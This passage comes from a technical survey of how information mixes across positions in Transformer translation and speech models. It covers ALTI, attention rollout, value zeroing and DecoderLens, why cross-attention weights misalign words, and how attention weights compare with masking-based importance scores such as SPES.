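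$$d_{ij} = \lVert \widetilde{u}_i - T_i(u_j) \rVert_1$$

A smaller distance means a larger contribution. ALTI turns the distances into shares that add up to 1:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ \lVert \widetilde{u}_i \rVert_1 - d_{ij})}{\sum_{k} \max(0,\ \lVert \widetilde{u}_i \rVert_1 - d_{ik})}$$

A vector of zeros lies at distance $\lVert \widetilde{u}_i \rVert_1$ from the output, so with this cutoff a token counts only if its vector is closer to the output than a zero vector is.

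This invented example has two dimensions and three tokens. If we ignore $\epsilon$, the output at "her" is the sum of the three vectors, (3, 3), and its Manhattan length is 6.

| Token | Transformed vector | Euclidean length | Share by length | Distance to output | ALTI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | (4, 1) | 4.1 | 53% | 3 | 60% |
| teacher | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 18% | 4 | 40% |
| job | (−2, 1) | 2.2 | 29% | 7 | 0% |

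By length, "job" matters more than "teacher", but its ALTI share is zero because its vector points away from the output. Yet without "job" the sum would be (5, 2), quite a different vector. The ALTI share measures how much a token's vector resembles the result, so it can miss a token whose vector changed the result without resembling it.

### Attention rollout: from one layer to the whole encoder

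The shares for one layer form a $J \times J$ matrix $C$, with one row per updated position. They describe the vectors entering that layer, which above the first layer are already mixtures. To get back to the words, ALTI borrows a procedure called attention rollout from Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. It treats the encoder as a graph in which the share of $j$ in $i$ is the weight of the edge between them. The amount of word $j$ in a higher vector is the product of the weights along a path, summed over all the paths that connect the two. Matrix multiplication does exactly this:

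$$R^{l} = C^{l} \cdot C^{l-1} \cdots C^{1}$$

Suppose a sentence has two tokens and the encoder has two layers. In each layer, "her" takes 0.7 from itself and 0.3 from "teacher", while "teacher" takes 0.8 from itself and 0.2 from "her". After the second layer, the share of "her" in its own vector is $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.55$, where the second product is information that went from "her" to "teacher" and back. The other 0.45 comes from "teacher". If the decoder then drew only on the position of "her", attribution to positions would assign everything to "her", even though almost half of the information came from the word "teacher".

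Abnar and Zuidema applied this to attention weights averaged over the heads. To account for the residual connection, they mixed each attention matrix $W$ with the identity matrix $I$ in equal parts, $A = 0.5W + 0.5I$. They tested the result on a six-layer encoder trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. For each word, they compared the attention score with the effect of blanking out that word. The rank correlation for raw attention weights fell from 0.69 in the first layer to −0.11 in the third and was 0.29 in the last. For rollout, it rose from 0.32 in the first layer to 0.71 in the last. They caution that the method makes many simplifying assumptions.

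Under the fixed 50% rule, the path that uses only residual connections carries $0.5^6$, or 1.6%, of a word through six layers. A word can keep a larger share only by attending to itself or through information that returns from other positions. ALTI doesn't need this rule because its shares already include the residual.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà compared the methods on BERT and two related encoders by deleting the highest-scoring tokens and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class fell. For BERT on short film-review sentences, the average drop was 0.317 for ALTI, 0.223 for integrated gradients and 0.074 for attention rollout. Replacing the ALTI shares with Kobayashi and colleagues' lengths, while keeping the same matrix product, gave an average drop of 0.134. ALTI's rankings were also more consistent than the gradient methods' across ten BERT models that differed only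 in their random starting weights.

ALTI leaves out the feed-forward network, which can't move information between positions but can amplify or discard what attention has just brought in. Ferrando and colleagues found that including the normalization that follows the network made a negligible difference to their results, but they did not include the network itself.

### 10%, 93% and 41%

Published estimates of how much of a word remains at its own position seem to contradict one another:

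| Study | Model | What it measured | Result in the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), *On Identifiability in Transformers* | BERT, 12 layers | Share of the gradient from the token itself | 10.7% (median) |
| Brunner and colleagues | BERT, 12 layers | Tokens recovered from their final vectors | 93% |
| Ferrando and colleagues | German–English translation, 6 layers | ALTI share of the token itself | 41% |
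| Ferrando and colleagues | M2M-100, 12 layers | ALTI share of the token itself | 47% |

For the first row, Brunner and colleagues took the derivative of each hidden vector with respect to every input embedding and divided the norm of each derivative by the sum of the norms. The token's own share had a median of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. The inputs averaged 58 tokens, so even 10.7% is well above the roughly 1.6% that each other token would have if the remaining 89% were spread evenly. In the last two layers, the token at the position was still the largest contributor in 70% of cases. Most of the rest came from close neighbours, although distant tokens contributed more in the upper layers than in the lower ones.

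The 93% measures how often a token can be identified from its final vector, not how much of that vector comes from the token. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to predict a token's input embedding from its final vector, then looked for the nearest match among the tokens of the same input. A random guess among 58 tokens would be right about 2% of the time. A correct match requires only some trace of the word that distinguishes it from the other tokens in the input, and a vector can hold such a trace while most of its content comes from elsewhere. Brunner and colleagues likewise say the two findings needn't conflict, since a token can gather context and still keep the essence of the original word.

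The recovery rate also depends on training a map for the purpose. Without one, looking for the nearest input embedding worked well up to the fourth layer and then steadily less well. A map trained on the first layer recovered fewer than 70% of tokens in the top two layers. So the vector still contains the word's identity, but the encoding changes with depth. The experiment doesn't show that a later component, such as a translation decoder, would use that information.

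The gap between 10.7% and 41% has several possible causes, and the published results don't separate them. A gradient norm is almost never exactly zero, so each of 57 context tokens adds something to the total. ALTI sets the contributions of distant vectors to zero, which divides the total among fewer tokens. The gradient also passes through the feed-forward networks, which ALTI skips. The inputs differed too, and a longer input divides the total among more tokens. Neither study applied both measures to the same model.

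The models also learned different tasks. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, estimated the mutual information between an input token and its vector at each layer, that is, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In a language model trained to predict the next word, information about the current token fell with depth. In a masked language model, when a token had been swapped for a random one, its vector lost information about the random token and gained information about the correct one. A translation encoder never has to replace its input with another word in the same language, so training puts less pressure on it to discard information about that input. Ferrando and colleagues report that the ALTI curves for their two translation models closely match Voita and colleagues' mutual information curves. Agreement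 between two different measures is some evidence that the higher share is a property of the models and not just a product of ALTI.

M2M-100 kept more of each token than the smaller model despite having twice as many layers, so it mixed far less per layer. If we ignore information that leaves a position and returns, keeping 47% after twelve layers corresponds to keeping about 94% in each layer, compared with 86% for the six-layer model.

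In translation models, more than half of an encoder output comes from the rest of the sentence by ALTI's measure, but the output probably still represents its own word more than any other. That is usually enough to identify which source word an output word translates. It isn't enough for questions like the one about the Dutch pronoun, which depends on what information from "teacher" the encoder output at "her" might contain. Answering those requires propagating the scores at the encoder outputs back through the encoder's matrix product, which an extension of ALTI does for the whole encoder-decoder.

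### Value zeroing

Another way to measure mixing is to stop it and see what changes. Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, introduced value zeroing for this purpose. To measure how much position $i$ depends on token $j$ in a given layer, it sets $j$'s value vector to zero in every head, runs the rest of the layer and compares the new output $\hat{u}_i^{\neg j}$ with the original output $\hat{u}_i$:

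$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\big(\hat{u}_i^{\neg j},\ \hat{u}_i\big)$$

The queries and keys stay the same, so the attention weights don't change. Deleting the token from the layer's input would redistribute the weights, and the measured difference would include that effect. Because $\hat{u}_i$ is the output of the whole layer, the score also accounts for the feed-forward network.

Mohebbi and colleagues tested value zeroing on BERT with sentences in which one word determines the correct form of another. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the hidden word must be "do" because "pictures" is plural. BERT chose the right form in 96% of cases, so it must have used the deciding word. Raw attention weights gave this word lower scores than random scoring did. The length-based analysis that includes the residual and normalization suggested that the model couldn't use the word at all, while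 value zeroing gave it a high score across the layers.

They then trained a separate classifier on each layer to predict singular or plural from the vector at the hidden word. The classifier did better in the layers where value zeroing scored the deciding word higher (a rank correlation of 0.65). For input × gradient the correlation was −0.96, so they conclude that gradients are unreliable for analysing individual layers. But a falling gradient may be accurate. Once a layer has copied the information that "pictures" is plural into the vector at the hidden word, later layers can get it from there and no longer need the position of "pictures". The gradient measures how much the rest of the model still depends on a position, whereas value zeroing measures how much one layer moves between positions.

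To test whole predictions, they used rollout to combine the layers, then compared the scores with the effect of blanking out each input word. Value zeroing had the highest correlation, but it was still low, at 0.26 for the original BERT and 0.31 for a version fine-tuned on the task, against 0.17 and 0.19 for ALTI. ALTI and value zeroing each came first in the paper that introduced it, and both sets of tests used encoder-only models. More recently, Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that value zeroing was among the three methods whose maps most helped a second translation model learn. Their experiment tested the maps' usefulness rather than their faithfulness.

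Value zeroing can't produce a figure comparable to the 41%. When it zeroes a token's value vector, the residual connection still carries the token's previous vector through, so the score leaves out the main way a word's information stays at its position. Mohebbi and colleagues did this deliberately. They argue that the residual dominates measures such as Kobayashi and colleagues', and that a large residual doesn't mean the original word has survived, because above the first layer the residual already contains context. This is a good reason not to treat one layer's residual share as the word's share. It applies less to ALTI's final figures, because the matrix product traces the residual's content back to the input.

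### DecoderLens: what the decoder can use from each layer

All of these methods assign numbers to vectors. Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, instead let the model's own decoder turn an intermediate encoder layer into text. They stop the encoder after layer $l$, apply the final normalization $f$ and let the decoder attend to the result, with no extra training:

$$\text{DecoderLens}(\mathbf{x}, l) = \text{Dec}\big(f(\text{Enc}(\mathbf{x})_l)\big)$$

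The clearest results come from a small model that Langedijk and colleagues trained on logic problems. Given a formula, it has to output true or false values for the variables that make the formula true. When the decoder read the output of the third of six encoder layers, it could already solve formulas such as "a and not b and c", in which each variable's value can be read off separately. For "not d, or else not a, but not both", it set both variables to false, as if each "not" stood alone. With the fourth layer's output, it answered correctly. On test formulas made of two such either-or parts, the decoder using the third layer treated the variables separately in at least one part 87% of the time. They conclude that each position first collects local information, and that the variables exchange information only in later layers.

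Translation showed a similar progression. Langedijk and colleagues applied the method to a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB, translating 1,012 sentences between English and five other languages. One sentence said that a man named Siminoff had appeared on a shopping television channel in late 2017. Given the first encoder layer's output, the decoder wrote fluent French that was unrelated except for mentioning television. With the fourth layer, it used the right words but related them wrongly, writing that the television channel had been put up for sale. With the fifth, it wrote that Siminoff had appeared on the channel. With the seventh, it added that this was a shopping channel, and with the eleventh, it added "late". For the French, Italian and Dutch pairs, translation quality rose sharply about halfway up the encoder, but translation into Xhosa and Zulu showed no such rise.

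Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, needed more encoder layers before its decoder produced anything useful. In the 24-layer version, decoding from the first seven encoder layers gave empty transcripts for most recordings, and decoding from the next several gave irrelevant words. In one example, the transcript was almost correct from layer 15, with "not news" for "not in use", and the error disappeared at layer 21. Translating speech into English took more layers than transcribing it.

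Langedijk and colleagues asked three sizes of Flan-T5 for the capital cities of 193 countries. When the country names were capitalized, an intermediate encoder layer gave more correct answers than the last one. When the names were in lower case, the last layer was always best. They suspect the tokenizer causes this difference, because it split 188 of the lower-case names into several pieces but only 87 of the capitalized ones. The encoder has to combine the pieces of a split name before the model can look up the capital, so in this case it must mix information across positions to represent the word.

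DecoderLens doesn't show where in the sentence a layer holds its information, because the decoder attends to every position. An empty or irrelevant output may mean that the layer lacks the information, or that the decoder can't use the form in which it is encoded because the decoder learned only from the last layer. Langedijk and colleagues call this second case representational drift and suggest it may explain the poor intermediate results for Xhosa and Zulu. A correct output is therefore stronger evidence of what a layer contains than a failure is of what it lacks. A trained adapter between the intermediate layer and the decoder could reduce the drift, but it might then be hard to separate what the layer contained from what the adapter learned to add.

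## Why does cross-attention often point to the wrong word?

If an encoder output mostly represents its own word, the cross-attention weights should show which source word the decoder is translating. They often did in older recurrent models with a single attention layer, but in a Transformer the largest weight may fall on the full stop or on the source word for the previous output token. This happens partly because of how researchers read the weights, and partly because the model uses almost no information from the source at some steps.

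### Scoring an alignment

To read a word alignment off the attention weights, researchers choose a decoder layer, average the weights over its $H$ heads and link each output token to the source position with the largest average:

$$\hat{\jmath}(t) = \arg\max_j \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_{tj}^h$$

Human alignments link whole words, so when the tokenizer splits a word, researchers typically average the attention weights over the pieces of an output word and add them over the pieces of a source word. They mostly use forced decoding because the human alignments were made for existing translations, not for the model's own output.

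Annotators mark some links as sure and others as possible, for cases where a reasonable person could go either way. Let $S$ be the set of sure links, $P$ the set of possible links (which includes the sure ones) and $A$ the links taken from the model. The alignment error rate is

$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

In the source map of the Dutch sentence "De leraar verliest zijn baan", the highest source scores link "De" to "her" and the other four words to the right source words. Suppose annotators marked the links for "De", "leraar", "verliest" and "baan" as sure, and the link between "zijn" and "her" as only possible, because the genders differ. Sure links also count as possible, so three of the map's five links are sure and four are possible, and the error rate is $1 - 7/9$, or 22%. If the map had left "De" without a link, the rate would be $1 - 7/8$, or 12.5%.

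A wrong link is therefore worse than a missing one, so it matters how researchers handle cases where the largest weight falls on the end-of-sentence token. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) count this as "no link" in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They suspect that earlier studies removed the token, which would move the link to the word with the next-largest weight.

The choice of layer matters even more. *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) tested a six-layer German–English Transformer and found alignment error rates of 88%, 72%, 57%, 54%, 82% and 94% from the first decoder layer to the last. Linking words by how often they occur together in the training data gave 53%, slightly better than the best layer. On Chinese–English, the best layer had an error rate of 45%, compared with 66% for this baseline.

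Other German–English results for plain attention weights are hard to reconcile with these. Ding and colleagues got 53.4% from the final layer, which had the worst score in Li and colleagues' model. Kobayashi and colleagues got 47.7% from their best layer, and a third group got 33.3% from the fifth. How each group treated the end-of-sentence token may explain part of the disagreement. A difference of a few points between methods means little unless the same researchers measured both.

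### The token just read or the token about to be written

When the decoder predicts $y_t$, its latest input token is $y_{t-1}$. In the lower layers, the state that produces the cross-attention queries mostly represents this input token. A lower layer may therefore attend to the source word for $y_{t-1}$, and a reader who expects an alignment for $y_t$ will see this as a mistake.

In an example from Kobayashi and colleagues, when the decoder had just read "a" and was about to write "student", its earlier layers attended to the German "ein" and its later layers to "Schüler". Researchers had already noticed that alignments in recurrent models could be off by one position. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) argued that attention doesn't function as a word alignment, and pointed out that the encoder in those models also mixed the whole sentence into every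 word's vector.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, proposed aligning $y_t$ with the weights from one step later, when $y_t$ is the decoder's input. On German-to-English, this cut the error rate from 33.3% to 20.9% without any change to the model. The shifted weights worked best in the third layer, whereas the 33.3% came from the fifth. To check the reasoning behind the shift, they trained small networks to recover tokens from the decoder's hidden states, much as Brunner and colleagues had done for BERT. The networks recovered the input token more than 98% of the time at every layer, but the output token at most 83.5% of the time, and they did poorly on it at the lower layers.

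The layers' roles change during training. Early on, layers 3 and 4 aligned the input token, and layers 5 and 6 aligned the output token. As translation quality improved, layer 4 switched to the output token and layers 1 and 2 began to align the input token.

Aligning to the input token gives much better word alignments, but it uses the weights at step $t+1$, which can't explain why the model wrote $y_t$ because $y_t$ is already part of the prefix. Under forced decoding, $y_t$ may be a word that the model would never have chosen. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) make this objection in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*. They argue that the low error rates reflect how closely the decoder's vector for an input word resembles the encoder output for its translation, more than how the source influenced the output. They therefore base their analysis on the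 output token.

### Attending to a token that contributes nothing

Ferrando and Costa-jussà studied why output alignments contain so many errors. They trained a German–English Transformer with six layers and four heads per layer on 1.9 million sentence pairs, and tested it on 508 pairs with hand-made alignments. Their running example is "Herr Kommissar, liebe Kolleginnen und Kollegen! Zunächst herzlichen Dank, Herr Burtone, für Ihren Bericht." In the reference translation, the greeting is "Commissioner, ladies and gentlemen" and the rest is "I should like to begin by thanking Mr Burtone for his report".

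In the fifth decoder layer, the best one for output alignment, many words of this translation attended mainly to the end-of-sentence token or the final punctuation mark, which Ferrando and Costa-jussà call finalizing tokens. They sorted the errors into five types, three of which involve these tokens: ordinary words that should have linked elsewhere, words with no direct translation, and the last pieces of split words. These three types made up 60.6% of all errors across the test set with alignment to the output token, and 38.7% with alignment to the input token. The other two types were function words that pointed to the next content word and words that pointed to some other ordinary token.

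The explanation they propose depends on the softmax. Attention weights over the source must add up to 1, so the decoder has no direct way to attend to nothing. It can get the same effect if one source position has a value vector of almost zero length. When nearly all the weight goes to that position, the sum of the vectors $F_t(e_j)$ is close to zero, and the output of the cross-attention block is approximately

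$$\widetilde{y}_t \approx \text{LN}\left(b + \widetilde{y}^{\,s}_t\right)$$

This is the decoder's own state, carried past the source by the residual connection, plus a constant. The layer has skipped the source.

The value vectors fit this account. In the Burtone sentence, the end-of-sentence token's value vector had almost zero length in every head. In each of five models trained from different random starting weights, either the end-of-sentence token or the final punctuation mark had a tiny value vector. In the fifth model, it was the punctuation mark. Which token gets the tiny vector thus seems to be an accident of training, perhaps because any token that appears in nearly every sentence would do.

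Ferrando and Costa-jussà think the encoder output at the end of the sentence holds very little information about the whole sentence, even though the encoder mixes information across positions. They found that the encoder outputs of the finalizing tokens had negative cosine similarity with all the others across the test set, but left a closer study of this to future work. The lengths of the value vectors matter more, because a head that shrinks the encoder output at that position to almost nothing passes almost none of it to the decoder, whatever it contains.

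### Measuring source and prefix with noise

If the model skips the source at some steps, its predictions at those steps should depend mainly on the prefix. To test this, Ferrando and Costa-jussà added random noise to the source embeddings, left the prefix alone, and recorded how much the probability of the next token varied. The noise on each embedding had a standard deviation of 1% of that embedding's length. With $N$ noisy copies $\hat{\mathbf{x}}^n$ of the source and $\bar{P}$ the mean probability over them, the contribution of the source is the variance

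$$C_S(y_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(P(y_t \mid \mathbf{y}_{<t}, \hat{\mathbf{x}}^n) - \bar{P}\Big)^2$$

The contribution of the prefix, $C_T$, is the same variance with the noise on the prefix and the source intact.

For noise this small, a first-order approximation shows what the measure captures. If $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the embedding of source token $j$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, then

$$C_S(y_t) \approx \lambda^2 \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lVert \mathbf{v}_j \rVert^2 \, \lVert \nabla_{\mathbf{v}_j} P(y_t \mid \mathbf{y}_{<t}, \mathbf{x}) \rVert^2$$

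This measure is close to a saliency score for a whole sequence, and it saturates in the same way, so $C_S$ and $C_T$ will both be small when the model gives a token a probability close to 1. Comparing $C_S$ with $C_T$ at one step is therefore safer than comparing $C_S$ across steps.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà also computed smoothed saliency scores for individual prefix tokens. In the Burtone sentence, "gentlemen" depended heavily on the prefix, where "ladies" had a high score. "By" relied mainly on the prefix, with "begin" scoring highest, and "thanking" strongly influenced "for". The tokenizer split the name "Burtone" into "bur", "t" and "one". The first piece depended almost entirely on the source, while the later pieces also drew on the pieces before them. The words that relied most on the prefix also attended most to the finalizing tokens. For "and" and "gentlemen", the output vector of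 the whole cross-attention block was short.

Over the full test set, they counted the tokens that gave more than half of their attention to the finalizing tokens. The share was 49.1% for prepositions and similar words, 33.9% for particles and 30.7% for subordinating conjunctions, but only 6.8% for numbers. They conclude that function words are more prone to this. Their counts support that only loosely, since determiners (9.4%) and auxiliary verbs (4.5%) are also function words, and the share for nouns was 24%. A better predictor than word class may be how strongly the preceding words determine the next one, as they do for the noun "gentlemen".

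This evidence shows only that short value vectors, attention to the finalizing tokens and reliance on the prefix are correlated, and much of it comes from one sentence. Ferrando and colleagues later examined the role of the residual connection directly, and a study of speech models correlated attention weights with measured importance.

### Weighting attention by what it moves

A large weight can multiply a vector of almost zero length, so the weight alone is a poor measure of what cross-attention takes from a position. Kobayashi and colleagues made this argument a year before they extended their analysis to the residual connection and normalization. They score each position by $\lVert F_t(e_j) \rVert$, the length of the vector that enters the sum.

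Suppose that one head gives the end-of-sentence token a weight of 0.9 and "Kollegen" a weight of 0.1, and that their transformed vectors have lengths 0.1 and 5. The weighted vectors in the sum then have lengths 0.09 and 0.5, so the vector from "Kollegen" is more than five times as long even though its weight is a ninth as large.

They first applied the score to BERT, which puts large weights on the separator token in every input. The weight on this token and the length of its transformed vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors and the two largely cancelled out. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. This supports an earlier hypothesis that a BERT attention head attends to the separator when the head's function doesn't apply to the input.

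In a German–English translation model, scoring by vector length instead of attention weight reduced the alignment error rate from 47.7% to 41.4% for the output token and from 29.8% to 25.0% for the input token, using the best layer each time. The end-of-sentence token again had large weights but short vectors. In one example, scoring by length corrected two misalignments that the weights had produced.

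They also found that the layer with the longest vectors on average had an alignment error rate of 25.0% for the input token and 83.0% for the output token. They did not explain the difference, but it probably comes from scoring the same layer against two different tokens. If a lower layer mainly retrieves the source word for the token that the decoder has just read, it will nearly always be wrong about the next one. This is a problem for anyone who treats the strongest cross-attention as an explanation of the current prediction, because the largest contributions from the source seem to arrive where the decoder is still processing its previous word.

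Ferrando and Costa-jussà tried a blunter correction, setting the weights on the finalizing tokens to zero and linking each output token to the best remaining source word. This lowered the error rate to 39.3% for the output token and 23.5% for the input token. When they also gave more weight to heads with larger gradients, the rates were 38.5% and 22.1%. They take the improvement to mean that the model still attends to the relevant source words while relying mostly on the prefix. They may well be right, but the corrected alignment describes how much the model used the source less accurately, because it hides the steps at which the model skipped the source.

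### Saliency as an aligner

Ding and colleagues had replaced attention weights with smoothed gradients. To check that smoothing alone wasn't responsible for their lower error rates, they averaged attention weights over the same noisy inputs, and the German-to-English error rate rose by about two points. Switching from attention weights to smoothed gradients lowered the error rate from 38.5% to 27.3% for a convolutional model, from 42.8% to 31.4% for a recurrent model and from 53.4% to 36.4% for the Transformer. The Transformer's attention was the most concentrated of the three but the least accurate, which fits the later finding that much of it goes to the finalizing tokens.

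They prefer the dot product of gradient and embedding to the mean absolute gradient because it has a sign. In one German sentence, "nur" ("only") had no counterpart in the reference translation, but the absolute gradient gave it a high score for "should". The signed score was strongly negative, meaning that "nur" made "should" less likely, so it produced no link between the two words. The 36.4% calls for some caution because they chose the amount of noise using 30 sentences from the test set, as the data included no hand-aligned development set.

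The table lists percentage error rates for German-to-English Transformers. The last two rows are statistical word aligners, which have no access to the translation model.

| Method | Output token | Input token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, best layer (Kobayashi and colleagues) | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Vector lengths, best layer (Kobayashi and colleagues) | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| Attention weights without finalizing tokens (Ferrando and Costa-jussà) | 39.3 | 23.5 |
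| Smoothed saliency (Ding and colleagues) | 36.4 | – |
| Attention weights, selected layer (Chen and colleagues) | 33.3 | 20.9 |
| fast_align | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| GIZA++ | 21.0 | 21.0 |

Ferrando and colleagues got 38.8% for the output token by scoring the fifth decoder layer's cross-attention with ALTI's distance measure. This measure is one component of ALTI+, their extension of ALTI to the decoder.

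People who only want good alignments can do better than any row of the table. Chen and colleagues trained a small extra attention module on top of a frozen translation model, using the shifted alignments as labels. The module added 1.4% more parameters and reached 15.8%. They used it to insert dictionary translations at the right point in the output, which raised German-to-English quality from 32.3 to 34.8 BLEU, a score based on overlap with a reference translation. The module doesn't affect the translation model's output, so its alignments don't explain why the model chose a word.

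### "Gentlemen" after "ladies"

In early 2021, Ferrando's *Major Breakthroughs in... Interpretability in Neural Machine Translation (IV)* still described word alignment as well suited to evaluating attribution methods. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's paper from the same year points out that this test has an important flaw because it ignores words that the model predicts from the prefix.

"Gentlemen" in the Burtone sentence is such a word. An annotator would presumably link it to "Kollegen", but when the model produces it, the prefix reads "Commissioner, ladies and", which has few other likely continuations in English. The noise measure indicates that the model relied heavily on the prefix at this step, and the saliency scores point to "ladies". A faithful attribution map would therefore have a high score for "ladies" and low scores for the whole source, including "Kollegen".

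Such a map does badly on the alignment test. The error rate doesn't count prefix scores, so the map gets no credit for "ladies". The arg max then picks the source token with the highest score, though all the source scores are low and may barely differ. If that token is the full stop, the link is wrong. If it is the end-of-sentence token and the researcher counts that as "no link", the sure link to "Kollegen" is missing. An attribution method would score better if it always highlighted the dictionary translation of each output word, whether or not the model had used it. GIZA++ nearly does this, and it gets 21.0% without any access to the model that the other methods try to explain. No method in the output-token column comes near that.

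The effect is large enough to distort averages. Li and colleagues used occlusion to find whether the most influential single token for each output word was in the source or in the prefix, and used the same scores to align the words. On German–English, the alignment error rate was 33.9% for source-driven words and 65.2% for prefix-driven words, which were about three in ten. Prefix-driven words are also harder to align in themselves, since fast_align had error rates of 22.6% on the first group and 38.5% on the second. But fast_align's gap was 16 points, compared with 31 for the translation model's scores. The extra gap is roughly what one would expect if the model used the source less for those words.

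Ding and colleagues advise against using word alignment as a benchmark for saliency methods, although their own method did well on it. An alignment error can come from the translation model, the interpretation method or ambiguity in the human alignment, and they could not separate the three. They recommend tasks with a clear right answer, such as subject–verb agreement.

Alignment errors are still informative for words that should come from the source. Li and colleagues found that wrong alignments tended to occur with translation errors, and that misaligned source-driven words seemed to account for some of the bad translations. If the map for a name or number points to the wrong source word, the translation is worth checking. A wrong alignment for "gentlemen" may only mean that the model had already written "ladies".

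## How closely do cross-attention weights match measured importance?

Human alignments can't show which parts of the input the model used. A more direct check is to mask parts of the input, measure how much each prediction changes, and compare the result with the attention weights. Researchers began debating these comparisons in 2019, but mostly for classifiers.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

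Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained recurrent networks with a single attention layer to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if the attention weights explained a prediction, the weights would agree with other measures of importance, and changing them would change the prediction. Neither held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between the weights and gradient scores averaged 0.37. In one negative review, the largest weight fell on "waste", but Jain and Wallace found very different weights that emphasized "was" and left the output at 0.01. The correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the recurrent encoder with one that doesn't mix information between words, and they suspected that this mixing caused the weaker agreement.

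Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights. The film reviews average 179 tokens and the classifier reduces each review to one number, so many weightings will produce the same answer, and finding a second one doesn't make the first one false. Jain and Wallace had also changed the weights separately for each example, without a model that would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to copy the original predictions with different weights. These models succeeded, but their weights differed less from the originals. On three of four datasets, the new weights also worked poorly in a simpler classifier that scores each word separately. For detecting diabetes in hospital notes, this classifier had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.50 with the new weights, 0.75 with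 the original ones and 0.40 with equal weights. They concluded that whether attention is an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation, and advised caution to anyone looking for the single faithful one.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) avoided the mixing problem by intervening at the attention layer. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Large weights were only a noisy predictor of large effects. For ten of the 16 models with encoders, on more than half of the test examples, flipping the decision took fewer removals when the vectors were ranked by gradient than when they were ranked by weight.

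These results don't transfer directly to translation. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) trained models with all attention weights fixed at equal values. Text classifiers lost about half a percentage point of accuracy, while translation models lost about half their score on average. The classifiers barely needed attention, so it isn't surprising that other weights gave the same predictions. Vashishth and colleagues argue that attention in these classifiers only acts as a gate on each word, whereas in translation the weights also depend on the decoder's current state.

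In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) ran the alternative-weights test on a recurrent German–English translation model. When the model produced "accessible", its largest weight was on "verfügbar" ("available"). They removed that weight and put the largest one on "alle" ("everyone"), and the model still produced "accessible". Across the test set, they tried random permutations, equal weights and removing the largest weight. For 68% of function words but only 21% of content words, at least one of these changes left the output word the same. With all the weights set to zero, no content words stayed the same, and the only function words that did were commas.

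Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies to the 68% figure. The difference between content words and function words is more informative, because it suggests that the model often needed the right source position to predict a content word but could often predict a function word from the prefix.

Unlike these models, a Transformer decoder has several cross-attention layers with several heads each, so researchers have to decide which weights to use. Studies of self-attention in encoders such as BERT don't settle how closely cross-attention weights match importance, because the residual connection in self-attention carries one of the tokens that the weights score, whereas in cross-attention it carries the decoder's own state.

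### SPES: masking a recording 20,000 times

*Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) compares Transformer cross-attention weights in speech models with importance scores from SPES, a masking method that Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024) introduced.

The input to these models is a spectrogram, a grid that records the energy of the sound in 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. SPES first groups neighbouring cells with similar energy into patches, at three levels of detail: 400, 500 and 600 patches per second of audio. To limit computation, the number of patches stops growing after 7.5 seconds. SPES then masks each patch with a probability of one half by setting its cells to zero, which is the average energy after normalization. It repeats this 20,000 times. With the prefix fixed, the effect of the $n$th masking on output token $y_t$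 is the KL divergence between the model's distribution for the original recording $\mathbf{x}$ and for the masked one $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}^n$:

$$r_n = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid \mathbf{y}_{<t}, \mathbf{x}) \,\big\|\, P(\cdot \mid \mathbf{y}_{<t}, \tilde{\mathbf{x}}^n)\big)$$

Let $M_n$ be a grid with 0 in the masked cells and 1 elsewhere. The score of each cell is the average effect of the maskings that covered it:

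$$A = \frac{\sum_{n} r_n\,(1 - M_n)}{\sum_{n} (1 - M_n)}$$

Each SPES trial removes about half of the recording, so the method can detect audio that matters only when other audio is missing. Occluding one patch at a time would miss such audio.

Fucci and colleagues tested faithfulness with a deletion score. They zeroed the spectrogram in 5% steps, starting with the highest-scoring parts, recorded the word error rate at each step, and took the area under the curve. A score near 100 means that removing a small part of the spectrogram was enough to ruin the transcript. SPES scored 92.5 on English transcription. Masking single cells at random instead of patches gave 71.4, and replacing the KL divergence with the change in the token's own probability gave 87.4. The maps also fit the phonetics of the words, with high scores above 4,000 Hz for "so", where "s" has much of its energy, and a peak around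 300 Hz for "no", where "n" does.

### Setting up the comparison

Papi and colleagues studied a base model (125 million parameters), a small model (474 million) and a large model (878 million). The base model transcribes English. The other two transcribe English and Italian and translate between them. The researchers tested the models on recordings from the European Parliament, about three hours in English and six in Italian.

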